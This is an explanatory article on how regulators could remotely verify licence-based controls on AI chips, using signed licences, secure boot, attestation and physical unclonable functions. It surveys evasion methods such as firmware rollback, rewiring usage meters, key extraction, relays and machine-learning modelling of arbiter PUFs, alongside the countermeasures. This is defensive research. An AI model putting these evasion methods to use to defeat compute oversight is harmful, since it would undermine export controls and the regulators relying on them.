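# Remote verification of chip-level controls with physical unclonable functions and attestation

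## What a regulator needs to confirm about a distant chip

A chip-level control is a function in a chip's circuits or firmware that limits or reports what the chip does. (Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its basic functions. The manufacturer writes it and can usually update it after the sale.) Several research groups have proposed such controls for the chips that train and run large AI models, because a government can restrict who buys a chip but has little power over it afterwards. A control on the chip moves with it, but the owner may profit from removing the control, and the regulator may be on another continent. Remote verification means checking from a distance whether the control is still in place.

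Suppose an American company sells a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation, to a data centre abroad, on the condition that the GPU runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a small digital file that the regulator issues and renews. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version from RAND, a US research organisation, in which an expired licence cuts the GPU to 1% of its performance. An owner without a licence would therefore make the GPU a hundred times faster by removing the check.

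*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes what the licence file could contain: the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the identifier of the one chip it applies to, and a serial number. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in just under eight days. The chip counts down the cycles as it runs. When the count reaches zero, it checks for the next licence. If there is none, Petrie's version halts the chip completely instead of slowing it.

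An on-site inspection can confirm where chips are on the day of the visit, but they can be moved afterwards. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recounts a reported case in which a smuggler moved 2,400 AI chips to China through Malaysia. On paper, the buyer was a Malaysian shell company, which got the chips through a reseller. The chips first went into a data centre in Malaysia, where an inspector would have found nothing wrong, and were later moved to China.

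### Where the proposals came from

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models, and raised the possibility of exempting chips that had it. In January 2024 CNAS and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy released *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" and sketched a security module that would block a chip if it lacked up-to-date firmware or a required operating licence. RAND's 2024 study, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, discussed similar ideas under the name "hardware-enabled governance mechanisms", and the licence scheme became known as offline licensing. Petrie's firmware design followed in April.

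In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) made a more ambitious proposal in *Interim Report*, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). A separate processor next to the AI chip could enforce many different rules, including a licence requirement, and the hardware should withstand tampering even by states. A workshop the same month brought hardware security researchers into the discussion and led to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The licensed GPU is still a proposal, and in April 2026 Ansari classed hardware-enforced licensing as requiring research and development.

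### What protects the licence

The owner can attack the licence check in several places, and the defences supply most of the vocabulary of the subject.

If the GPU accepted any file in the right format, the owner could write their own licence, so the regulator signs each licence digitally. Signing relies on two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that the regulator keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Producing a valid signature requires the private key, but checking one requires only the public key. Changing a single digit of the licence makes the check fail. The GPU carries a copy of the public key and rejects any licence that fails the check. In Petrie's design, this copy is stored in the firmware, so an attacker would target the firmware next.

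Secure boot is the usual defence. When the GPU powers on, a small piece of code that the owner cannot change checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, and the firmware runs only if the signature is valid. In practice the manufacturer signs a hash of the firmware, which is a short, fixed-length string computed from the whole file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The code that checks the signature is part of the root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour every later check depends on.

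Petrie points out that firmware the manufacturer released before the licence check existed also carries a genuine signature, so an owner can remove the control by reinstalling it, without forging anything. To prevent this, the GPU needs a record of the oldest version it may run, and the owner must not be able to change that record to an earlier version. Fuses can hold the record. Each fuse is a microscopic link on the chip that stores one bit and cannot be restored once a current burns it, so a row of fuses forms a counter that can only increase.

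The same kind of counter could record which licences the chip has already used, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If every licence burned one fuse, licences of 10^15 cycles would need around 240 fuses over five years of continuous use. Petrie suggests issuing longer licences, but the owner would then have more running time left when the regulator decides to stop renewing.

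Secure boot and the licence check run inside the GPU, so a regulator abroad cannot see whether the check is protected. Evidence that it is has to come from remote attestation, in which the GPU sends a signed report of its identity and its measurements. A measurement is a hash of firmware or settings, taken before they are used. The regulator, as verifier, compares it with a reference value, the measurement that approved firmware should produce. The GPU and its host computer together are the prover. The GPU signs the report with its own private key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to that chip.

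An owner could still record a good report, remove the licence check, and send in the old report every month. To prevent this the verifier opens each exchange with a nonce, a fresh random number, and the GPU has to sign the nonce together with the measurement:

$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{Sign}(\text{private key},\ \text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{measurement})$$

The bars mean that the two items are joined end to end in one message. A report made before the verifier chose the nonce has only a negligible chance of containing it. Petrie uses the same technique in the other direction for chips without secure memory. The chip puts random data into its licence request, so an old licence does not match the new request.

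Some processors generate such reports about the code running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine. The regulator still has to trust whoever built the TEE's root of trust. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) suggests reducing that dependence with open-source hardware and imaging, so that people other than the manufacturer can compare a finished chip with its design.

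### Five questions in place of one

A regulator can send a nonce and get back a correctly signed report with the right measurement even if the GPU no longer needs its licence. One of the attacks on Petrie's list is tampering with the signal wires that feed the usage meter. A GPU modified in this way still runs genuine firmware and returns a fresh report with a matching hash, but its licence countdown never reaches zero.

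So "is the control still in place?" covers several questions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Question | What the owner might do | What the verifier can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which chip is answering? | Let one untouched GPU answer for a hundred altered ones | A key unique to the chip, held in fuses or derived from a physical unclonable function |
| What firmware does it run? | Load modified firmware, or an old version without the licence check | Remote attestation, with measurements to compare against reference values |
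| Is the answer current, and where does it come from? | Replay an old report, or pass the challenge to a GPU in another country | A nonce against replay; a time limit on the reply to bound the distance |
| Has anyone altered the hardware? | Rewire the meter, or open the package to extract a key | Seals, sensors and enclosures that record tampering or react to it |
| Does the control still act? | Disable the circuit that slows or halts the chip | A test, such as letting a licence expire and measuring the chip's speed |

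A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or object whose responses depend on random manufacturing variation that nobody can deliberately reproduce. It is an alternative to having the manufacturer write a key into the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes one such key, an identity key that NVIDIA burns into the fuses of its H100 data-centre GPU during manufacture and that only one security processor on the chip can read.

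Identity comes first in the table because the firmware report and the timing evidence both depend on it. If the owner has copied the key out of the GPU, an ordinary computer can sign any measurement the owner chooses. CNAS describes location checks in which a chip returns a "ping" from a server and officials calculate the greatest distance the chip could be from that server. That calculation applies to whatever device holds the key and sent the reply, so if the key has left the GPU, the GPU could be anywhere even if the reply arrives on time. Passing a challenge to another device and presenting its answer as one's own is called a relay. A nonce does not protect against a relay, because the other device can sign the fresh number.

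The last row covers a direct test of the licence check, while the other rows (identity, firmware, timing and physical condition) only give grounds for inferring that the check works. Petrie's design is also least detailed on the last row. Petrie says only that the defence against an owner who disables the halting mechanism will depend on how engineers implement it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a later design that responds to the worry that a physical attack on firmware-based licensing could target a single point of failure. It spreads thousands of small hardware blocks across the chip, each of which checks for authorisation separately.

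### The owner as the attacker

Most work on chip security has aimed to protect the user. O'Gara and colleagues list its usual aims as keeping secrets from leaking, stopping attackers from hijacking a program, protecting the root of trust and preventing the theft of intellectual property. A licence check must instead withstand the chip's owner, who may want to break it and has physical access to the chip. Video games face a similar problem, though the rewards for cheating are smaller. Many rely on a security module in the player's own computer to prevent it, as CNAS notes.

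The security features on current AI GPUs come from cloud computing, where a TEE protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machines. This looks close to what a regulator needs, because the design already treats the operator as an adversary. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's protections assume that an attacker may control the host's operating system, intercept traffic between the main processor and the GPU, load different firmware, or remove the GPU from the machine. They don't cover attacks that open the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside, partly because modern packaging makes such attacks difficult and they are likely to destroy the chip.

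That limit is reasonable when an attacker stands to gain only one customer's data. It is much less reassuring when the attacker owns thousands of identical GPUs, can afford to ruin a few dozen while learning how to attack them, and has years of undisturbed access. Ansari quotes RAND's judgement that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Regulators also differ from users of confidential computing, the cloud use of TEEs, in needing to know why a chip has stopped responding. Confidential computing doesn't guarantee that the service will stay available, and a hostile host can always cut it off. A GPU that stops responding to a regulator might be broken, in a warehouse, or running at full speed with its licence check removed. The regulator can refuse to renew the licence until the GPU reports again, and Petrie suggests requiring attested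 proof that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more. This puts pressure on an owner whose GPU still needs licences, but an owner who has already removed the check loses only the regulator's goodwill.

How much that goodwill matters depends on the owner, and the January 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguishes three settings on roughly this basis:

- In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. A large cloud company with a reputation to lose might fit.
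- In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. A front company that hopes to keep buying chips belongs here.
- In an *openly adversarial* setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

Remote verification is most useful against an owner who would tamper with the chip covertly, because the risk of exposure can change what the owner does. If the owner tampers openly, the regulator can at best learn from verification that the control is no longer in place.

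Ansari instead sorts attackers by their means, into companies, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. The two schemes do not match, because a state that has signed a treaty may own the world's best laboratories and still badly want to avoid getting caught. Ansari concludes that evasion should cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance does, while for states it is enough that an attack leaves evidence, as with nuclear inspections. The argument relies on laboratory attacks being so slow that even a state could not plausibly edit thousands of chips one at a time. It does not apply to a stolen key, which software can copy easily.

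How well a chip stands up to physical attack is the subject of a small vocabulary of its own. O'Gara and colleagues use "anti-tamper" for any measure that makes physical interference harder, and define four narrower terms:

- *Tamper-proof*: no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to succeed.
- *Tamper-resistant*: the attack costs more than some of the relevant attackers can spend, but not all of them.
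- *Tamper-evident*: the attack may succeed, but an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply.
- *Tamper-respondent*: the device acts when it detects an attack, for example by deleting its keys.

Whether a chip is "tamper-proof" in this sense depends on which attackers it must withstand. The same GPU could be tamper-proof against a reseller but only tamper-resistant if the attackers include a state. CNAS proposed starting with tamper-evident chips in places that officials can occasionally visit, and working towards tamper-proof ones. It estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

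A tamper-evident seal is useful only to a verifier who can inspect it. To alert a verifier abroad, physical damage has to change what the GPU can send. A tamper-respondent device does this by erasing its signing key, so it can no longer produce a valid report. O'Gara and colleagues describe another method, in which the enclosure is itself a PUF and the device derives its key from the enclosure's manufacturing variations. Drilling through the wall, even with the power off, prevents the device from deriving the correct key.

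## How physical unclonable functions identify a chip

Somebody has to write an identity key into a chip's fuses, as with the one in NVIDIA's H100, and whoever does so could keep a copy. The key also stays in the fuses when the power is off, so an attacker with laboratory equipment can look for it there. A physical unclonable function (PUF) instead gets its bits from slight differences in transistors and wires, which vary even between chips made to the same design on the same production line.

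Two groups at MIT published the idea in 2002. Ravikanth Pappu and colleagues shone a laser through small blocks of epoxy containing glass spheres. The scattered light formed a speckled pattern that depended on the exact position of the spheres, and the group reduced each pattern to a string of 2,400 bits. Moving or turning the block slightly produced an unrelated pattern, so a single block had billions of possible challenges. *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) applied the idea to ordinary chips and introduced the abbreviation "PUF". Its circuits measured how long signals take to cross wires and gates. These delays can vary randomly by 5% or more from chip to chip.

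Under Gassend and colleagues' 2002 definition, a PUF must respond quickly, and an attacker who has measured it for a limited time and then lost access must be unable to predict its response to a random new challenge. Most of the problems since then have been with unpredictability.

### Three circuits

An *SRAM PUF* uses static random-access memory, the fast memory found inside most processors. Each memory cell stores one bit in a loop of two inverters, which are gates that output the opposite of their input. The loop is stable in two states, 0 and 1. When the power comes on, the cell holds no data and settles into one of these states. Its two inverters have the same design, but their transistors switch at slightly different voltages, and in most cells this imbalance tips the loop the same way every time. Reading 256 cells before any software writes to them therefore gives 256 bits, nearly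 all of which are the same at each start. The bits that change come mainly from cells whose inverters are almost perfectly balanced.

A *ring-oscillator PUF* also uses loops of inverters, but each loop has an odd number of them. The signal comes back inverted after every lap, so the loop keeps switching at a frequency set by its delays. The chip has many loops of identical design. A challenge selects two of them, the chip compares their frequencies, and the response is 0 if the first loop is faster and 1 otherwise. Comparing two loops on the same chip removes much of the effect of temperature, because heat slows both.

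In an *arbiter PUF*, two signals start together and race through a row of stages, often 64 or 128. Each stage takes one bit of the challenge. The signals go straight on if the bit is 0 and swap paths if it is 1. At the end, a small circuit called the arbiter detects which signal arrived first and outputs one bit. The designer makes the two paths as equal as possible, so that tiny manufacturing differences decide the race. A 256-bit response takes 256 challenges, but even 64 stages allow 2^64 challenges, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

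### Weak and strong PUFs

Researchers call a PUF *weak* if it has few challenges and *strong* if it has a great many. An SRAM PUF is weak because its only real challenge is being switched on. Anyone who sees the response once will always know it, so the chip keeps the response internal, corrects the noisy bits, and uses the result to make a secret key.

An arbiter PUF can send its responses off the chip because the next check can use a different challenge. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) sets three conditions for a strong PUF: nobody, including the manufacturer, can build a second one that behaves the same; nobody can read out all its challenge-response pairs within days or weeks; and nobody can predict its response to a random challenge, even with many other pairs to learn from. A 64-stage arbiter PUF easily meets the second condition,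 since reading out every pair at a million challenges a second would take more than 500,000 years.

Ring oscillators are a borderline case. With 256 loops there are 32,640 possible comparisons, but they are not independent. If loop A is faster than loop B, and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C. All the responses follow from one ranking of the 256 loops, and a ranking holds at most about 1,684 bits of information.

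The terms "weak" and "strong" are misleading, because a weak PUF is not necessarily less secure. An SRAM PUF, for example, has only one challenge, so there is no pattern across challenges for an attacker to learn. The international standard ISO/IEC 20897 uses "confined" and "extensive" instead, but most papers have kept the old terms.

### Enrolment and the table of pairs

To recognise a chip later, a verifier must first record something about it while the chip is in trusted hands. This step is called enrolment. With a strong PUF, the manufacturer or regulator sends the chip a set of random challenges and stores the responses in a table. In a later check, the verifier picks some unused rows, sends their challenges to the chip, compares the responses with the stored ones, and deletes the rows.

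The verifier uses each row only once, so nobody can replay a recorded response. An unused challenge serves the same purpose as the nonce in a signed report. The table has to stay secret, but it needs to cover only a tiny fraction of the possible challenges. If the unused rows run out, Gassend and colleagues suggest "recharging" the table by returning the chip to the authority for new measurements.

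A regulator could easily store the table. Monthly checks of 256 challenges for five years would use 15,360 rows, and with 64-bit challenges and one-bit responses the table would take up about 125 kilobytes per chip. The timing of enrolment matters more, because a chip already in a foreign data centre has no table. If its owner supplied the first readings, the regulator would have only the owner's word that they came from that chip.

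### How close two readings have to be

Two readings of the same chip rarely match exactly, because temperature, supply voltage and ageing all affect the circuits. The verifier therefore counts the bits that differ, a number called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in two positions, so their Hamming distance is 2.

Two versions of the distance matter here. The *intra-chip distance* compares repeated readings of one chip and measures noise. The *inter-chip distance* compares the responses of two chips to the same challenges. Designers want the intra-chip distance to be close to 0% of the bits and the inter-chip distance to be close to 50%. (A higher inter-chip figure would be no better. If two chips disagreed on every bit, flipping all the bits of one response would give the other.)

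Suppose a response has 256 bits, and each bit has a 5% chance of changing between readings of one chip and a 50% chance of differing between two chips. If the bits are independent, the distance between two responses, meaning the number of bits that differ, has mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, where $n$ is the number of bits and $p$ is the chance that a given bit differs.

| Comparison | Chance that a bit differs | Expected distance | Standard deviation |
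| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same chip, two readings | 5% | 12.8 bits | about 3.5 bits |
| Two different chips | 50% | 128 bits | 8 bits |

Suppose the verifier accepts any response that differs from the enrolled one in at most 64 bits. The right chip fails only if its distance is nearly 15 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of around 10^-27. A wrong chip passes only if its distance is at least 8 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10^15. A million chips form about 500 billion pairs, and the chance that at least one pair has responses within 64 bits of each other is only about 1 in 8,000.

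These odds assume independent bits, but real bits may be correlated. The 2,400-bit strings from the glass blocks varied only about as much as 233 independent bits would. The odds also assume that different chips differ in 50% of their bits, which is not guaranteed.

Imam, Javaid and Munir (2026), in *A Novel FPGA Delay Structure to Improve Ease of Implementation*, put several arbiter PUFs on identical circuit boards, each with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. The responses of the standard design with crossing paths differed by only 3.44% between boards. That is about 9 bits in a 256-bit response, so a threshold of 64 bits would accept any of these boards as any other. The wiring of the two paths was unequal in the same way on every board, and this outweighed the random differences.

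Imam and colleagues combined the outputs of four arbiters and tuned the delays in software, which raised the difference between chips to 48.49% across 17 boards. Their design was noisier, with 93.62% of bits repeating correctly, but taking the majority of seven readings raised this to 97.31%. They skipped the manual wiring that had given earlier researchers good figures from the older designs, and the designer of a custom chip can lay out both paths symmetrically from the start. Someone still has to measure the difference on finished chips, because high repeatability doesn't guarantee it. The design with a 3.44% difference repeated 99.57% of its bits but was useless for identifying a chip.

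### Why an arbiter PUF is predictable

An arbiter PUF with 64 stages has 1.8 × 10^19 possible challenges, but a few dozen numbers describing its manufacturing variation determine all its responses.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the time gap between the upper and lower signals after stage $i$, and let $c_i$ be the challenge bit at that stage. If the signals go straight on, the stage adds a small delay difference $\alpha_i$ of its own. If they cross, the upper signal becomes the lower one, so the existing gap changes sign, and the stage adds a different amount, $\beta_i$:

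$$\Delta_i = \begin{cases} \Delta_{i-1} + \alpha_i & \text{if } c_i = 0 \\ -\Delta_{i-1} + \beta_i & \text{if } c_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

Each further crossing flips the sign of everything accumulated so far. What an early stage contributes to the final gap therefore depends on whether the number of later crossings is odd or even. For a PUF with $n$ stages, the following product keeps track of the signs:

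$$\Phi_i(c) = \prod_{k=i}^{n} (1 - 2c_k), \qquad \Phi_{n+1} = 1$$

Each factor is +1 for a challenge bit of 0 and −1 for a bit of 1. Collecting the delay differences into a list of weights $w$ gives the additive delay model, with the response $r$ written as +1 or −1:

$$r = \mathrm{sign}(w \cdot \Phi(c)) = \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} w_i\,\Phi_i(c)\right)$$

The attacker knows the challenge and can calculate $\Phi(c)$ from it. Only $w$ is secret, and for 64 stages it contains 65 numbers that stay the same for every challenge. Each observed challenge-response pair narrows down their possible values.

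Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, give an example small enough to follow by hand. It has three weights, and the attacker has seen three responses, which reveal that these sums are all positive:

$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3, \qquad w_1 + w_2 - w_3, \qquad w_1 - w_2 + w_3$$

The attacker wants to predict the sign of $w_1 - w_2 - w_3$. Adding the last two known sums gives $2w_1$, so $w_1$ must be positive, and it counts positively in the unknown sum too. Guessing "positive" is right just over 70% of the time, compared with half the time for an unpredictable PUF.

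With 65 weights and thousands of pairs, the attacker uses a computer for the same task. The weights define a flat boundary in the space of all $\Phi(c)$, with the +1 responses on one side and the −1 on the other. Finding such a boundary from examples is one of the easiest problems in machine learning.

### What the modelling attacks achieved

In 2002, Gassend and colleagues considered the most plausible attack on a PUF to be modelling it from its responses to chosen challenges, but they expected this to be very hard. They argued that a software counterfeit would need delays accurate to within 0.01% for the whole circuit. Their argument relied on circuits in which delays do not simply add up, whereas the delays in an arbiter PUF are very nearly additive.

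Rührmair and colleagues measured how many challenge-response pairs an attacker needs to model a PUF. The table gives their results for PUFs with 64-bit challenges. It covers the plain arbiter PUF and two designs meant to resist modelling. An XOR arbiter PUF sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and outputs only whether an odd or even number of them gave a 1. In a feed-forward PUF, extra arbiters partway along the race set some of the later stages.

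| PUF | Pairs used | Accuracy on new challenges | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arbiter | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| Arbiter | 2,555 | 99% | 0.13 seconds |
| Arbiter | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| XOR of 4 arbiter PUFs | 12,000 | 99% | 4 minutes |
| XOR of 5 | 80,000 | 99% | 2 hours |
| XOR of 6 | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
| Feed-forward, 8 loops | 50,000 | 99.5% (best of 40 runs) | 47 minutes per run |

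A real 64-stage arbiter PUF reproduces about 95% of its own responses when the temperature changes by 45°C, so a verifier who allows for that noise cannot distinguish the chip from a model that predicts its responses with 95% accuracy. The threshold of 64 wrong bits in 256 allows even more error. A model that was right only 80% of the time would get about 51 bits wrong on average and would pass about 98% of the time.

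Adding stages barely helps, because the number of pairs an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the number of stages. Going from 64 stages to 128 squares the number of possible challenges but only about doubles the number of pairs needed. Deleting used rows from the table does not help either. A regulator who sent 256 challenges a month would have revealed 2,560 pairs after ten months, enough for anyone who had recorded the exchanges to predict the unused rows with about 99% accuracy. A chip owner with free access to the circuit could collect pairs much faster. Arbiter PUFs can process around a million challenges a second, so collecting 18,050 pairs would take about 18 milliseconds.

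The 2010 results came from simulated PUFs, but real chips fit the additive model too. In a 2013 follow-up, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues found that the attacks worked about equally well on data from real circuits. Georg Becker also attacked a commercial RFID tag (a small radio label of the kind used in access cards) that relied on a PUF, and built a software clone that the test software accepted as genuine.

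### How designers replied

The XOR design looked like the best defense because each added arbiter PUF multiplies the attacker's work. In figures that Becker presented, the number of challenge-response pairs needed rises from 12,000 for four arbiter PUFs to 90,000 for five and 750,000 for six. According to the thesis *From XOR PUF to CDC XOR PUF*, earlier attacks had used 30 million pairs for eight and 350 million for nine. An eavesdropper, who sees only what the verifier sends, would have trouble collecting that many. But an owner who can query the circuit a million times a second would have 350 million pairs in about six minutes, and the only remaining obstacle would be computing time.

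Noise limits how many arbiter PUFs a designer can combine, since one wrong output is enough to flip the result. If each PUF gives a wrong bit 5% of the time, a combination of six is wrong about 23% of the time. A 256-bit response would then contain about 60 wrong bits on average, and the verifier with a threshold of 64 wrong bits would reject the genuine chip in about a quarter of checks. Repeating each measurement and taking the majority result reduces the noise.

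Attackers then found a use for the noise in the responses. If the response to a challenge changes from one try to the next, at least one of the races inside the PUF was probably close to a tie. *Breaking XOR arbiter PUFs with chosen challenge attack* (2025) describes a 2015 attack that used this information to model the component PUFs one at a time, so that combining them no longer multiplied the attacker's work. Designers could counter this either by making the responses so reliable that the noise carried no information, or by adding an interface that blocked repeated challenges.

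The 2025 attack gets around both. It sends groups of related challenges instead of repeating one, and combines what the responses reveal, so it works even on an XOR PUF with no noise. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs With Chosen Challenge Attack* (2025) confirmed this in simulation and on an FPGA. It also describes an effective countermeasure, but the extra circuitry is large relative to the PUF.

Other designs have had similar histories. Fei and colleagues list the interpose PUF, which inserts the output of one XOR PUF into the challenge of another, as proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020. A feed-forward variant from 2020 was broken in 2024. *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs*, published in 2022, reported attacks on XOR, feed-forward and interpose PUFs that needed about a tenth as many challenge-response pairs as earlier attacks, on both simulated and real circuits.

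Researchers continue to publish designs that appear to resist modelling. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) tested one with 32-bit challenges and responses. Standard methods such as random forests predicted each bit with 50% to 51% accuracy, about as good as guessing, and never got a whole response right. This is encouraging but weak evidence of security. The models reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they had memorised the pairs without finding a pattern. Either no pattern exists or these methods were unsuited to finding it. Attacks on arbiter PUFs, for example, usually convert the challenge to $\Phi(c)$ first, and an attacker who did not know that step would overestimate how hard those PUFs are to learn.

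Fei and colleagues point out that a lack of successful attacks may only mean that nobody has yet built the right one. They propose calculating how much any attacker could learn from a given set of challenge-response pairs, whatever the method. They estimate that even a single pair from a 64-stage arbiter PUF produces a measurable bias of around 0.1 to 0.2 in the responses to other challenges, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for a feed-forward design. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) makes the simpler recommendation that papers always report how many pairs an attack needed along with its accuracy, since two PUFs whose responses can both be predicted with 95% accuracy may differ enormously in the number of pairs required.

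Another defence against modelling is to hide the PUF's responses without changing the PUF itself. Gassend and colleagues proposed the *controlled PUF*, which outsiders can reach only through a control circuit built into it. The circuit can restrict the challenges and hash each response before sending it out. The attacker then sees only hashes, which are useless for fitting the weights. Rührmair and colleagues agree that this stops modelling by anyone who does not open the chip. Someone who does open it can tap the responses before they are hashed, which is easier than measuring the delays because the responses are digital signals.

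To hide its responses by hashing them, the chip must first correct the noise, because a single wrong bit changes the whole hash. This makes the circuit less simple, and simplicity was much of the appeal of strong PUFs, which are mainly intended for small connected devices that lack the resources for ordinary cryptography. Even there, *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) finds that modelling attacks limit the use of arbiter PUFs where attackers can get at the device. A data-centre GPU has plenty of room for ordinary cryptography, and its owner may well be the attacker. A weak PUF that never reveals its response and supplies a key for signing is therefore the more natural choice for such a chip.

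A weak PUF is also vulnerable to physical attack. Rührmair and colleagues point out that an attacker who can tap signals inside the chip needs far fewer of them to break a PUF with one response than to model a strong PUF behind a control circuit. Despite their name, PUFs are not guaranteed to be unclonable, since researchers have physically copied SRAM PUFs in a laboratory.

### Which chip, but not what condition it is in

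If none of these attacks succeeds and the response to the regulator's challenge is 11 bits from the enrolled one, the enrolled PUF produced it. This doesn't show that the GPU still requires a licence to run, because the response depends only on the PUF's own memory cells, loops or paths. An owner can rewire the usage meter a few millimetres away without affecting them, and the distance will still average around 13 bits. Removing the licence check from the firmware doesn't affect the response either, because the cells power up in the same pattern whatever code runs afterwards.

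If the PUF is in a separate security chip on the circuit board, its response identifies the security chip, which an owner could move to another board.

To make a chip's identity depend on its physical condition, Gassend and colleagues proposed running the PUF's delay wires over the circuits that need protection, so that anyone drilling down to those circuits would damage the wires and change the responses. They had not yet tested this on real chips. The enclosure PUFs that O'Gara and colleagues describe apply the same principle to a whole package. Both designs protect only what the PUF covers, because a change that leaves its wires or walls intact does not alter the responses.

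## Deriving a signing key from a physical unclonable function

A verifier that compares PUF responses directly can allow for noise, for example by accepting up to 64 wrong bits in 256. But a signing key must be exactly right, because a private key with one wrong bit belongs to a different public key, and the verifier would reject everything it signed. If a chip used the start-up values of 128 memory cells as its key, and each cell had a 10% chance of changing between readings, all 128 would match the first reading about once in 700,000 attempts.

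The standard remedy comes from work on fingerprints and iris scans, which also vary between readings. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008) defines a fuzzy extractor as a pair of procedures. The first takes a noisy reading and produces a key and a public string. The second takes a later reading and the public string, and produces the same key if the two readings are close enough. The key must look almost perfectly random even to someone who has the public string. In work on PUFs, the public string is called helper data. The chip can keep it in ordinary memory and does not need to store the key.

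### How the correction works

The usual construction uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) that differ from each other in many positions. If a few bits of a codeword change, the resulting string is still closer to the original than to any other codeword, so a decoder can recover the original.

At enrolment, the chip reads its response $X$, picks a random seed, encodes the seed as a codeword $C$ and stores the helper data

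$$W = X \oplus C$$

where $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 1 wherever two bits differ. Later the chip takes a new reading $Y$ and computes

$$W \oplus Y = C \oplus (X \oplus Y)$$

The term in brackets has a 1 for each cell that changed since enrolment, so the chip has the old codeword $C$ with a few wrong bits, which the decoder corrects. The chip can then calculate $X = W \oplus C$ and hash it to get the key. Hashing also evens out any bias in the response, as *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) explains.

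The simplest code repeats each seed bit several times and decodes by majority vote. For example, if five cells read 10110 at enrolment and the seed bit is 1, the codeword is 11111 and the helper data is 01001. If the third cell later changes, the cells read 10010, and XORing that reading with the helper data gives 11011. Four of the five bits are 1, so the chip recovers a 1.

With 10% noise, a vote of five cells is wrong when at least three of them change, which happens 0.86% of the time. A 128-bit key needs all 128 votes to be right, so deriving it still fails about two times in three. The table shows how larger votes and a stronger code perform, assuming that cells change independently.

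| Code | Cells needed | Chance that the key fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote of 5 cells per bit | 640 | 67% |
| Vote of 15 | 1,920 | 0.43% |
| Vote of 31 | 3,968 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Vote of 5, then a BCH code | 1,890 | 1 in 2.3 million |

The last row uses a BCH code, named after its inventors' initials, that turns 24 bits into a 63-bit codeword and corrects up to seven errors in it. Six such blocks carry 144 seed bits. The design uses slightly fewer cells than the vote of 15 but fails about 10,000 times less often, because the code can correct seven errors anywhere among the 63 bits, while voting protects each bit separately and most of that protection goes unused.

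If a regulator oversees 100,000 GPUs that each restart once a month, the vote of 15 would produce about 430 failures a month, and the BCH design about one every two years. A second reading would often fix the problem, but until it did, the regulator could not tell a random failure from interference by the chip's owner.

How strong the code must be depends on the chip and its use. *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) assumes 15% to 25% noise and targets a failure rate of one in a billion. *SecuCode* (2018), which covers small devices powered by radio waves, found that the same 63-bit BCH code alone brought the failure rate below one in a million. It used a weaker code that needed only 248 cells, because the devices were more likely to lose power halfway through than to get the key wrong.

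Designers can also reduce the noise before correcting it. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) selects highly stable cells at enrolment, so the code has to correct only one error. Ring oscillators need error correction just as memory cells do, and Maes, Van Herrewege and Verbauwhede built a complete key generator from them in *PUFKY*, also with a BCH code.

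### What the helper data gives away

Anyone who sees the helper data 01001 in the five-cell example knows that the cells read either 10110, with a seed bit of 1, or 01001, with a seed bit of 0. If cells start as 0 and 1 equally often, the two readings are equally likely, so an observer learns nothing about the seed from the helper data.

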